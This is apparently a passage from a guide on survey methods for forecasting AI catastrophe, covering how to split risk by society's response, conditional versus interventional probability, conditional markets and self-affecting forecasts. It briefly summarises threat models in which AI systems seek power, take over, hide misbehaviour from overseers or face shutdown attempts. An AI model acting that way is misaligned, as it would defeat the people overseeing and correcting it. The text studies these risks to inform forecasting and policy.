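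## How can the probability of a response be elicited separately and combined with the risk?

If a question specifies society's response, the answer covers the risk only in futures where that response happens. An overall forecast also requires the probability of those futures and the risk in all the others. Survey organisers can ask each respondent for these figures separately and calculate the overall risk themselves.

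### Dividing up the future

The organisers first need a list of responses that don't overlap and that together cover every possibility. Suppose the question is about a catastrophe by the end of 2050. "Strong response" could mean that by the start of 2032 the United States, China and the European Union all enforce the kind of licensing system described earlier. "No new response" could mean that precautions at that date are no stronger than they were on 1 December 2026. "Modest response" would then cover everything else.

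The words "no stronger" make this branch include futures in which companies drop precautions they take now. The branches must cover those futures for the probabilities to add up to 100%. Including them here makes this branch slightly more dangerous than the no-new-intervention scenario, in which today's precautions stay in place. Organisers who also want a figure for that scenario need a separate branch for weakened precautions.

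Some government reactions, such as racing to build the most powerful AI first or sabotaging a rival's project, don't fit on a scale from weak to strong. Under the definitions above, a race without new precautions would count as "no new response", although it could be far more dangerous than carrying on as now. Sabotage is harder to classify, because it could slow a dangerous project or start a war, so the organisers would have to say whether it counts as a precaution. The arithmetic works as long as every future belongs to exactly one branch.

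Each respondent then gives the probability of each response and the risk of catastrophe if it happens. Here is one invented set of answers.

| Response | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Probability × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new response | 25% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Modest response | 45% | 16% | 7.2% |
| Strong response | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 16.2% |

The last column sums to 16.2%, which by the law of total probability is this person's all-things-considered estimate. Futures with no new response have a total probability of one quarter but contribute nearly half of the risk.

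When several people forecast, the organisers should calculate each person's overall risk before averaging. Suppose one person gives a strong response a 90% chance and puts the risk at 10% with it and 50% without it, for an overall risk of 14%. Another gives a strong response a 10% chance and puts the risk at 2% with it and 10% without it, for an overall risk of 9.2%. The average of their forecasts is 11.6%. If the organisers averaged the separate answers first, they would get a 50% chance of a strong response and risks of 6% and 30%, for an overall risk of 18%, which is higher than either person's forecast. This happens because the person who is more worried about the technology is also more confident of a strong response, and averaging the answers separately loses that connection.

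### When the total disagrees with a direct answer

Suppose the person in the table had earlier answered 10% when asked directly for the probability of a catastrophe. That answer and the calculated total of 16.2% can't both be right, but the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. The person may have forgotten about futures with no new response when answering directly, or may have exaggerated the risk in one branch after being asked to picture it.

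The organisers can show the respondent both figures and ask some follow-up questions:

- What did you assume governments and companies would do when you answered 10%?
- Do the three probabilities still look right to you, especially the 25% for no new response?
- Do the three risks still look right?
- Which answers would you like to change, if any?

It also helps to show which changes would produce 10%. If the three risks are right, the probability of a strong response would have to be about 69% instead of 30%, with the other two probabilities keeping the same ratio to each other. If the three probabilities are right, every risk would have to fall by about 38%, to roughly 19%, 10% and 3%. A respondent who finds both changes implausible has a reason to raise their direct answer.

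Sometimes the direct answer suggests an explanation. A direct answer of 30% would match the risk with no new response, so the respondent may have taken the question to exclude new measures. An answer below 5% or above 30% would be inconsistent with the three risks, whatever the probabilities, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the figures it combines.

The organisers shouldn't present 16.2% as the correct answer, since some respondents would adopt it just to be consistent. They should also keep the original answers, so that readers can see how much people changed their answers and in which direction.

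### What happened when forecasters tried it

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a more elaborate version of this procedure. They looked for events that would change people's estimates of AI risk, interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters and turning their ideas into 75 forecasting questions. They then asked eight superforecasters who were sceptical of the risk, and 11 experts who were concerned about it, how likely some of these events were and how much each would change their own probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

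Even people with excellent forecasting records found this hard. McCaslin and colleagues report that a forecaster's first answers often contradicted each other. The survey software multiplied the respondent's probability of the event by their risk given the event, and compared the product with their overall risk. The product can't be larger than the overall risk, because it includes only some of the futures that end in extinction. When it was larger, the software prompted the respondent to revise their answers.

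This check would not have caught the respondent who answered 10%, because each product in the table (7.5%, 7.2% and 1.5%) is below 10%. The contradiction is visible only in their sum, 16.2%, so organisers need to ask about every branch.

In a later survey, McCaslin and colleagues asked for a probability and a risk for each of the 16 possible combinations of answers to four yes-or-no questions, or 32 estimates in all. They considered this so demanding that they asked only the superforecasters to do it, and seven completed it. They made sure that each person's probabilities added up to 100%, and showed each person the overall risk that their estimates implied.

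The group's average risk was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey at least seven months earlier. Two of the seven had raised their own estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the intervening months or thinking through the scenarios may have changed these two people's minds. But those two changes could have raised the average only to about 0.8%. The rest of the increase may have arisen because the researchers averaged the probabilities and the risks separately across the group, which can distort the total, as in the example above.

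There were too few participants to infer much about what forecasters in general believe. McCaslin and colleagues also note that there is little experimental evidence on how best to elicit conditional forecasts, or on whether people make them accurately. Splitting a forecast into parts shows how each part contributes to it, but nobody has shown that this makes forecasts of catastrophe more accurate.

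#### Questions about shutting down an AI and failing to respond

Two of the study's questions concern what people do when AI goes wrong. One was whether, by 2050, developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it had sought power, for example by hacking or taking control of a bank account. The superforecasters gave this a 38% chance on average, and the experts 54%. If it happened, the superforecasters would raise their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of 2.4 on average, and the experts by a factor of 1.4.

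Shutting down a dangerous system can make people more worried because the event also reveals that AI systems do seek power, so the effect of the shutdown itself can't be worked out from these figures. The wording also requires only that developers attempt a shutdown, so it covers both successful and failed attempts, although the risk afterwards would be very different.

The other question was about an insufficient response to a disaster. For the answer to be yes, AI systems had to kill more than a million people by 2050 without any human intending it. A panel of experts also had to judge, within the following two years, that the world's response had cut the chance of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance and said that it would multiply their risk estimates by 23 on average. One person's strong opinion contributed a good deal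 to the question's high rating. The experts in the study did not answer this question.

We can't tell from the 6% how well the superforecasters expect society to respond. Someone who gave the disaster a 60% chance and an insufficient response to it a 10% chance would answer 6%. So would someone who gave the disaster an 8% chance and an insufficient response a 75% chance. "No" is just as ambiguous, because it covers both futures without such a disaster and futures in which one happens and the world responds well. Organisers could separate these possibilities by asking for the probability of the disaster, the probability of an insufficient response if it happens, and the risk of extinction in each case.

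Other questions lost society's response as the researchers wrote them. One expert had suggested a future in which AI systems lock many people out of an important part of their lives and the response is insufficient, for example a "crappy workaround". The final question specified how many people had to lose access to their money, the vote, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, but it didn't mention the response. Most of its thresholds required the harm to last at least three months or a year, which implies only indirectly that nobody had fixed it quickly. Both groups found this question the most informative of those about events by 2030.

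Another expert worried that there would be costly incidents with misaligned AI but little political interest in dealing with them. The researchers turned this into a question about whether one harmful event would happen and another would follow at least two years later. That is easier to verify than political interest, but a second event could happen despite a vigorous response, or be avoided by luck.

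### Risks and responses in the same survey

In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about both catastrophe and government action. The panel has 339 experts and collects forecasts monthly (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June and also included superforecasters and members of the public. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

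The catastrophe question was about AI directly killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Participants answered it under the panel's slow and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about 12 for 2030. Neither scenario specifies how society responds, so participants had to make their own assumptions, and some of their written reasons show that these differed. Forecasters disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before that happened.

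The same survey asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and the median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. The Institute's summary ties many other questions in the wave to a progress scenario, but not this one, so these appear to be overall forecasts.

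Working out how much restrictions would change the 10% risk under rapid progress requires the risk if a restriction happens and the risk if it doesn't, and both figures are missing. Even if exactly half of the rapid-progress futures include a restriction, many pairs of risks fit the published 10%. Concluding from the 50% and the 10% that restrictions would cut the risk to 5% means assuming that the 10% left restrictions out and that a restriction removes all the danger.

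| Risk with a restriction | Risk without a restriction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 12% | 8% | 10% |

The top row describes someone who thinks restrictions work very well, and the middle row someone who thinks they make no difference. The bottom row could describe someone who expects governments to act mainly if AI turns out to be especially dangerous.

To combine the two sets of answers, the panel would need for each progress scenario the chance of a restriction, the risk with one and the risk without one. With slow, moderate and rapid progress, that makes nine answers, plus the probabilities of the three scenarios.

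#### A real response that didn't count

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute judged that this did not meet the criterion, because the question was about restricting a release and Anthropic had already released the models.

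The directive was a serious intervention. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) concluded that, until Congress acts, American developers' flagship products can be suspended with little warning. But anyone who measured society's response by this question alone would have recorded no response.

Some forecasters had anticipated the problem. Those who expected a restriction to come late argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it, and that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action. Others expected an early restriction, partly because Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough to justify one. A forecaster could therefore give this question a low probability while expecting a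 great deal of regulation and corporate caution, in forms that the question doesn't count.

This affects the calculation as well as the forecast of the response. If organisers ask for the risk given that no government restricts a release, some respondents will picture a world in which nobody does anything, while others will include directives like the one in June. Organisers should state in the branch that other measures may still happen. The three-branch example is less ambiguous. A similar directive issued in 2027 and still in force at the start of 2032 would count as a modest response, because it would add to the precautions of 1 December 2026 without amounting to a licensing system.

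A better question might count any government order that stops people from using an AI model on safety grounds for at least 30 days, whether or not the developer has released the model. This would still leave out voluntary restraint, which needs either its own branch or a place in the definition of a modest response.

### A chain of steps with society inside it

Some estimates break the risk into parts without giving society's response a part of its own. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

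1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, costing, say, more than $1 trillion in total.
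5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gave a total of about 5%, which Carlsmith had raised to more than 10% by May 2022.

Society's attempts to correct the problem mostly fall under premise 5. By that point AI has already done about a trillion dollars of damage, and the remaining question is whether people can stop it. Under the heading "Correction", Carlsmith suggests that companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign international agreements, and a frightening enough failure might lead to previously unthinkable worldwide bans. Carlsmith notes that people have held back from powerful technologies before, including human cloning, and that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power.

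Carlsmith also gives reasons why correction might fail. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. They might try to train an AI system not to lie, but instead train it only to avoid lies they can detect. More capable systems may misbehave less often where people can see it, making the problem look solved. Even if most developers understand the danger, some may press ahead for profit or advantage, putting pressure on the others to follow.

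All of these considerations go into a single probability for premise 5. Separating them requires the same calculation as before, with every probability also conditional on premises 1 to 4.

Suppose that strong and weak correction are equally likely, and that humanity loses power in 10% of cases with strong correction and 60% of cases with weak correction. Premise 5 then has a probability of 35%. A reader who thinks strong correction has an 80% chance would put it at 20%. Because the overall estimate is a product, it falls in the same proportion, so a total of 5% would become about 3%. (These inputs are invented and are not Carlsmith's.)

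Society's responses can also affect the premises before premise 5. A ban on AI research could make premise 1 less likely, a tax or a liability law could weaken the incentives in premise 2, and compulsory testing could keep the dangerous systems in premise 4 from being deployed. Someone who wanted to know the risk without new government action would therefore have to reconsider almost every premise. Carlsmith's total is an all-things-considered estimate for this kind of catastrophe, but readers can't tell from it how much society's responses change the risk.

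Adding a separate step for society would lengthen an already long chain of premises. Carlsmith mentions a worry that people handle such chains badly, partly because it is hard to imagine how one's views would change if all the earlier premises turned out to be true. By premise 5, a respondent has to imagine politics in a world where AI has already caused a trillion-dollar disaster, and their view of today's politicians may be a poor guide to that.

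### Takeover risk at five levels of effort

Ryan Greenblatt's estimates centre on society's response. When asked for his probability of doom on a podcast from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works, he replied that it would "depend on how you operationalize this". *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) describes five levels of effort, which differ in how much political will they require and how much time they provide for safety work. An AI-written abstract of the post describes them as follows.

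| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time available for safety work | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Between A and E |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Between A and E |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Little or none | Between A and E |
| E | Almost nobody | None | 75% |

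These categories are more informative than "modest" and "strong" because they specify who acts and how much time they gain. But a short label can still hide assumptions. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the assumptions of Plan C include that a responsible company is in the lead and that its managers are willing to make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, such as slowing down for several months. A respondent who heard only that "the leading company uses its lead for safety" might picture a much smaller sacrifice.

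The risks at the two ends, 7% and 75%, are not enough to calculate an overall forecast. That also requires the risks for Plans B, C and D and the probability of each plan. Suppose Plan A has a 10% chance and Plan E a 20% chance. Together they contribute

0.10 × 7% + 0.20 × 75% = 15.7%.

The other three plans share the remaining 70% probability. If their risks were all close to 7%, the total risk would be about 21%, and if they were all close to 75%, it would be about 68%. A reader given only the range from 7% to 75% would therefore learn a lot about how much Greenblatt thinks effort matters but very little about what he expects to happen.

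According to the abstract, Greenblatt's analysis of the probabilities and risks led him to recommend working mainly on Plans C and D, and to stress the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. Such a recommendation depends on how much the risk falls from one plan to the next and how easily extra effort could bring about the change, so an overall forecast couldn't support it. For example, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points, if the plans themselves cause the estimated differences in risk. But that shift might be far harder to achieve than a smaller improvement inside one company.

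### Whether the response comes in time

The three-branch example sorts futures by the precautions in force at the start of 2032, so it misclassifies futures in which an earlier catastrophe prompts the strong response. Suppose a catastrophe in 2029 leads governments to introduce a licensing system in 2031. That future would count as a strong response followed by no catastrophe, or as a strong response that failed, although there was no strong response before the catastrophe. The organisers can fix this by sorting futures by the precautions in force at the start of 2032 or immediately before the catastrophe, whichever comes first.

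The speed of AI progress also affects how much warning people get. In the panel's ninth wave, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Carlsmith similarly argues that warning shots, early incidents in which weaker AI systems misbehave in ways people can still correct, leave researchers and governments little time to learn from the incidents if highly capable systems soon follow. A company can recall a product quickly, but other responses take much longer. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, and Carlsmith notes that the problem was still growing more than 30 years later.

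The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Assuming such an event happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Yet the median expert gave a 50% chance of a restriction on a release by 2030. The experts therefore seem to expect that governments will often act before a disaster of that size, perhaps because of smaller incidents or test results.

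The chance of a timely response may depend on how fast AI progresses. In the following invented example, a strong response has a 40% chance overall of coming in time, but a much higher chance if progress is slow.

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this rate of progress | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of a strong response in time | 60% | 10% |
| Risk with a strong response in time | 1% | 5% |
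| Risk without one | 4% | 20% |
| Overall risk at this rate of progress | 2.2% | 18.5% |

Weighting the two overall risks by the probabilities in the top row gives a forecast of 8.7%. If the organisers had asked only for the overall chance of a response and used 40% in both columns, the forecast would have been 7.3%. It would have been lower because 40% overstates the chance of a timely response in the column where one is less likely.

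Rapid progress might instead alarm governments into acting sooner, in which case using one figure for both columns would overstate the risk. Organisers who ask about the risk under different rates of progress should therefore also ask about the response under each rate.

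## What if the reaction depends on the danger, or on the forecast itself?

Governments are more likely to restrict AI if it proves visibly dangerous, so "the risk if governments respond" has two meanings. It can mean the conditional probability of a catastrophe, which is the risk in the futures where governments do respond, often because AI has frightened them. It can also mean the interventional probability, which is the risk if somebody imposed the response and changed nothing else. The two can differ so much that an effective response appears to make a catastrophe more likely when judged by the conditional probability.

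### How an effective response can look harmful

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is highly dangerous and a 50% chance that it is mildly dangerous. Without a government response, the risk of catastrophe is 40% if AI is highly dangerous and 4% if it is mildly dangerous. A response halves the risk in both cases. Governments have an 80% chance of responding if AI is highly dangerous and a 20% chance if it is mildly dangerous. The table applies these numbers to 1,000 possible futures.

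| Danger | Do governments respond? | Futures | Risk | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| High | No | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Mild | Yes | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Mild | No | 400 | 4% | 16 |

Governments respond in 500 of these futures, and 82 of those (16.4%) end in catastrophe. They do nothing in the other 500, and 56 of those (11.2%) end in catastrophe. Responding halves the risk, but it seems to add about five percentage points because AI is highly dangerous in most of the futures with a response and only mildly dangerous in most of the others.

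The interventional figures come from giving all 1,000 futures the same response. If governments always respond, 100 of the highly dangerous futures and 10 of the mildly dangerous ones end in catastrophe, a risk of 11%. If they never respond, the numbers are 200 and 20, a risk of 22%.

A minister deciding whether to support the response needs the 11% and the 22%. The overall forecast is 138 catastrophes in 1,000 futures, or 13.8%, and combining the risks with the probability of a response gives this result only if the risks are the conditional ones:

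0.5 × 16.4% + 0.5 × 11.2% = 13.8%.

The same sum with the interventional figures gives 16.5%, which is too high because it doesn't account for responses coming mostly where they are most needed.

The no-new-intervention figure, 22% here, is also interventional, because it describes what happens if nobody adds precautions however dangerous AI proves. The 11.2% is lower because it comes largely from futures in which governments had little reason to act. The shortcut described earlier, which calculates the chance of a response from the forecast and the risks with and without one, can therefore give the wrong answer. Here it would give (22 − 13.8) ÷ (22 − 11), or about 75%, when the real chance is 50%.

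How much the conditional figures mislead depends on how closely governments' behaviour follows the danger. In every row below, a response still halves the risk, and the interventional figures remain 11% and 22%.

| Chance of a response if danger is high / mild | Risk where governments respond | Risk where they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% / 40% | 12.8% | 18.4% |
| 70% / 30% | 14.6% | 14.8% |
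| 80% / 20% | 16.4% | 11.2% |
| 90% / 10% | 18.2% | 7.6% |

The better governments are at recognising danger, the worse their responses look.

The conditional figures can also be biased towards exaggerating what a law achieves. A government that passes a good AI law may be unusually competent, and its competence may prevent disasters in ways unrelated to the law. In the 2023 project with sceptics and concerned participants, the concerned group's median risk estimate was ten points lower if the US adopted several AI policies than if it did not. Either bias could have affected that difference. The group must think the policies themselves cut the risk by more than ten points if they took adoption mainly as a sign of danger, and by less if they took it mainly as a sign of competence.

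### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes this as the difference between seeing and doing. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he gives the example of a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. The shop can't tell from its sales records alone, because customers may have behaved differently when the price rose in the past.

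*The Effects of Interventions*, a textbook chapter by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), uses ice cream sales and crime as an example. Both increase in hot weather, so days with high ice cream sales tend to have more crime, but closing the ice cream shops would not reduce crime. Closing the shops breaks the link between the weather and sales, whereas looking only at days with low sales changes nothing.

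Pearl writes "do(R)" for an intervention that brings about R. If D stands for how dangerous AI proves, the two probabilities of a catastrophe C are

P(C given R) = sum of P(C given R and D) × P(D given R)

P(C given do(R)) = sum of P(C given R and D) × P(D).

The formulas differ only in the last term. The conditional version weights each level of danger by how common it is among futures with a response, which gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%. The interventional version uses the original fifty-fifty odds and gives 11%.

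Nobody can work out the interventional figures from the 16.4% and 11.2% alone. A respondent who thought that government interference raised the risk, and that governments were equally likely to interfere whatever the danger, might report the same two numbers. An organiser can distinguish the two respondents only by asking how the danger affects the chance of interference, or by asking for the interventional figures directly.

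Pearl, Glymour and Jewell warn that their method assumes an intervention has no side effects. Forcing patients to take a drug against their religious objections may not have the same result as giving it to willing patients. Similarly, a government might enforce a licensing law more strictly if it passed the law out of fear than if it did so as a favour to industry. A question can reduce this problem by specifying how well developers obey the law.

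### The argument over conditional markets

Economists and bloggers have debated the same problem in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. In a conditional market, the organiser cancels all trades unless a stated condition is met. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed "futarchy", a form of government that would use such markets to choose policies. One market could estimate how well a country would do with a new law, and another how well it would do without it.

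In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects that the prices are conditional, while a decision needs estimates of what an action would cause. Dynomight imagines a market on nuclear war that counts only if Donald Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other. But they would also reason that a president who gave this order was probably willing to take other risks, so the price would overstate the danger of the no-fly zone itself.

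Another of Dynomight's examples became a real experiment. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser would flip whichever coin had the higher price and cancel trades on the other. Anyone choosing a coin without further information should prefer A. But traders knew they would learn which kind of coin B was a day before the market closed. If it always landed tails, its price would collapse and they would get their money back, so a contract on B was worth far more than 59 cents. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson quotes Dynomight's report that traders bid B well above A.

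Hanson accepts that such prices mislead, but argues that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and somebody then uses that information to make the decision. The remedy is to let people with inside information trade and to make the decision at an announced time, before any new information comes out. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson describes the problem as rare overall.

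Even if Hanson is right about markets, surveys about AI catastrophe follow the sequence that causes the bias. Respondents answer now, evidence about the danger accumulates for years, and governments then decide what to do. Survey organisers cannot make governments decide on the day of the survey.

Critics also dispute that putting the market in charge would be enough. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a government considering a bailout before a possible economic crisis. The bailout might help, but its approval would suggest that traders expected a crisis, so contracts that assume approval would look like bad bets. According to this argument, the bias is largest when people have poor information about the underlying situation, as they certainly do with AI risk.

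A more promising remedy is to leave some decisions to chance. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes cancelling the trades 99.9% of the time and choosing a policy at random the other 0.1%. (EDT, or evidential decision theory, judges an action by what it would indicate as well as by what it would cause.) Trades count only when the choice is random, so traders can't infer anything about the danger from the choice. But markets that rarely settle may be easy to manipulate. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* calculates that if 1% of markets settled and officials followed the price 80% of the time, a company could risk about 160 times the value of a government contract on manipulation and still expect a profit.

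Survey respondents can imagine that governments choose their AI policies by lottery, even though real governments won't. A survey also avoids a problem that arises when forecasters are paid according to their scores. Suppose a tournament asks for the interventional risk but scores answers only in futures where governments respond. In the worked example, catastrophes follow 16.4% of responses, so forecasters would expect a better score for answering 16.4% than for answering 11%, the actual interventional risk. Organisers should therefore leave interventional answers unscored.

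The blogger Scott Alexander suggested another method in *Mantic Monday* (2026). Traders in a second market would predict what the conditional prices will be just before the decision, rather than the outcome under each choice. By the time those prices are set, traders would know most of the facts that might influence both the decision and the outcome.

A survey could similarly ask what well-informed people will estimate just before governments decide. If they know that AI is highly dangerous, they will put the risk at 20% with a response and 40% without one. If they know that it is mildly dangerous, they will say 2% and 4%. Averaging over the two possibilities gives the correct figures, 11% and 22%. But if only governments know, perhaps from secret tests, everyone else's estimates just before the decision will still be 16.4% and 11.2%. Alexander acknowledges that hidden information could leave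 some bias.

### Wordings for each figure

*Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* (philh, 2024) distinguishes what happens "in worlds where thing happens" from what follows "if I make thing happen". Survey questions can make the same distinction. The wordings below assume the question has already defined the catastrophe, the response and the dates.

| Figure | Wording | Answer in the example |
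|---|---|---|
| Overall forecast | What is the chance of a catastrophe, allowing for any response that may or may not come? | 13.8% |
| Conditional, with a response | Consider only the futures in which governments respond. In what percentage of them does a catastrophe happen? Allow for what the response suggests about how dangerous AI has proved. | 16.4% |
| Conditional, without one | Consider only the futures in which governments do not respond. In what percentage of them does a catastrophe happen? Allow for what their inaction suggests about how dangerous AI has proved. | 11.2% |
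| Interventional, with a response | Suppose governments respond for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI proves. What is the chance of a catastrophe? | 11% |
| Interventional, without one | Suppose governments do not respond, however dangerous AI proves. What is the chance of a catastrophe? | 22% |

It is uncertain whether respondents can follow the interventional wordings. The coin market suggests that people notice what a condition implies when money depends on it, but here they have to ignore the implication. Many will also wonder why governments would license AI for reasons unrelated to its danger, and will invent a reason. One might picture a trade deal between the United States and China, which would also suggest that the two countries were getting on well. A lottery avoids this:

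> Suppose a lottery decides whether governments adopt these rules, and they do adopt them. The result is not evidence about how dangerous AI is, so your view of the danger should stay the same.

This is artificial, but it tells respondents what to hold fixed.

Organisers can check whether a respondent has followed the instruction by asking for the chance that AI is highly dangerous, first with no assumption and then under the imagined response. In the example, someone who follows the instruction says 50% both times, while someone who treats the response as evidence goes from 50% to 80%. Organisers can also give respondents the numbers in the example and ask for the risk if a lottery imposes the response. An answer near 16% instead of 11% suggests that they are still treating the response as evidence. Passing this check shows that respondents understand the idea, but not that they apply it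 to their own beliefs.

If many people fail, organisers can ask about the danger explicitly. Each respondent would give the chance that AI proves highly dangerous, the chance of a response at each level of danger, and the four risks in the first table. These seven answers are enough to calculate all five figures, and respondents never have to imagine a response that comes for no reason. One drawback is that "highly dangerous" needs a definition, such as that AI systems would resist human control if nobody added safeguards. Two levels of danger are also crude, because governments may respond most often to the worst of the highly dangerous futures, which would leave some of the bias.

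### Forecasts that change the response

A published forecast can affect whether people respond. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures. If the measures work, the forecast looks wrong. A high estimate of AI risk could defeat itself in the same way by prompting precautions. A low estimate could also defeat itself if it made governments complacent and the risk rose.

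A high estimate can also be self-fulfilling. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide system to predict AI crises, warns that a trusted but gloomy forecast might cause panic, short-sighted competition for resources or a feeling that effort is pointless.

Forecasters sometimes factor in the reaction. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* estimates that when Trump announced tariffs, markets fell only about 10% as much as they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to last. Traders expected the government to see the fall in prices and change course, so the modest fall was not good evidence that the tariffs were nearly harmless.

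Suppose again that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30% with no new response and 6% with a strong one. Suppose also that the chance of a strong response is 20% plus twice the published risk figure, for figures up to 40%.

| Published figure | Chance of a strong response | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 22.8% |
| 17% | 54% | 17% |
| 30% | 80% | 10.8% |

A forecaster who publishes 30% causes enough alarm to reduce the risk to 10.8%, and one who publishes 5% leaves it at 22.8%. Only a forecast of 17% matches the risk that remains after it is published.

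### When can a public forecast be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any authoritative forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) with a result about prices, and Herbert Simon published a similar one about elections the same year. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains both results.

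Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which can't affect events, from a public one, which can. If x is the published figure and R(x) is the outcome it leads to, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the forecast is right when R(x) = x. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. So if R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the outcome must equal the forecast for at least one forecast from 0 to 1. In the example, they are equal at 17%.

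Continuity is a strong assumption about politics. Suppose governments have an 80% chance of a strong response if the published risk is at least 20%, and a 10% chance if it is lower. Publishing any figure below 20% then leads to a risk of 27.6%, and publishing 20% or more leads to a risk of 10.8%, so no published figure can be right. A law that took effect at a stated level of risk could produce a jump like this. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics, including Henshel in 1995, thought continuous reactions so unrealistic that the 1954 results would rarely apply. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

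There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose people give up when the published risk reaches 20%, so that the chance of a strong response falls from 80% to 10%. Publishing 10.8% then leads to a risk of 10.8%, and publishing 27.6% leads to 27.6%, so publishing the higher forecast leaves the world in much more danger even though both are correct.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) began the field of the same name, in which computer scientists study such effects. A prediction is performatively stable if it is the best one for the outcomes it helps to bring about. It is performatively optimal if no other available prediction would have a smaller error after having its own effect. In the example, both 10.8% and 27.6% are stable. Neither standard measures whether the outcome is good, so a forecaster who made a catastrophe certain could score as well as one who made it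 impossible.

One way to find a stable prediction is to keep revising it as results come in. In the example with one correct figure, a forecaster who started at 30% and then always published the risk that resulted from the previous forecast would move to 10.8%, then 20.0%, then 15.6%, approaching 17%. This works because people react fairly weakly to the forecast. If a small change in the forecast produced a larger change in the risk, the revisions could swing further apart.

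*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can find accurate predictions efficiently even if people's reactions change abruptly with the forecast. The method can vary the forecast at random. For example, if governments respond sharply once the forecast reaches 20%, a forecaster could publish 19.9% about 55% of the time and 20% the rest. The average risk would then be about 20%, matching the average forecast. Perdomo also shows that predictions can be accurate in this sense but of little use, because they explain none of the variation in outcomes.

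A forecaster can't use these results to decide what to publish about a one-off catastrophe. The 1954 argument still works if R(x) is a probability and changes smoothly, but it shows only that a correct figure exists. To find that figure, the forecaster would have to know how people would react to figures that nobody has published. With Perdomo's method, a forecaster learns this from many similar cases, and the guarantee becomes stronger as they accumulate. But we can observe only one future, which will show whether a catastrophe happened but not whether its probability was 17%. Many people also publish estimates of AI risk, so no single forecaster controls what the public hears.

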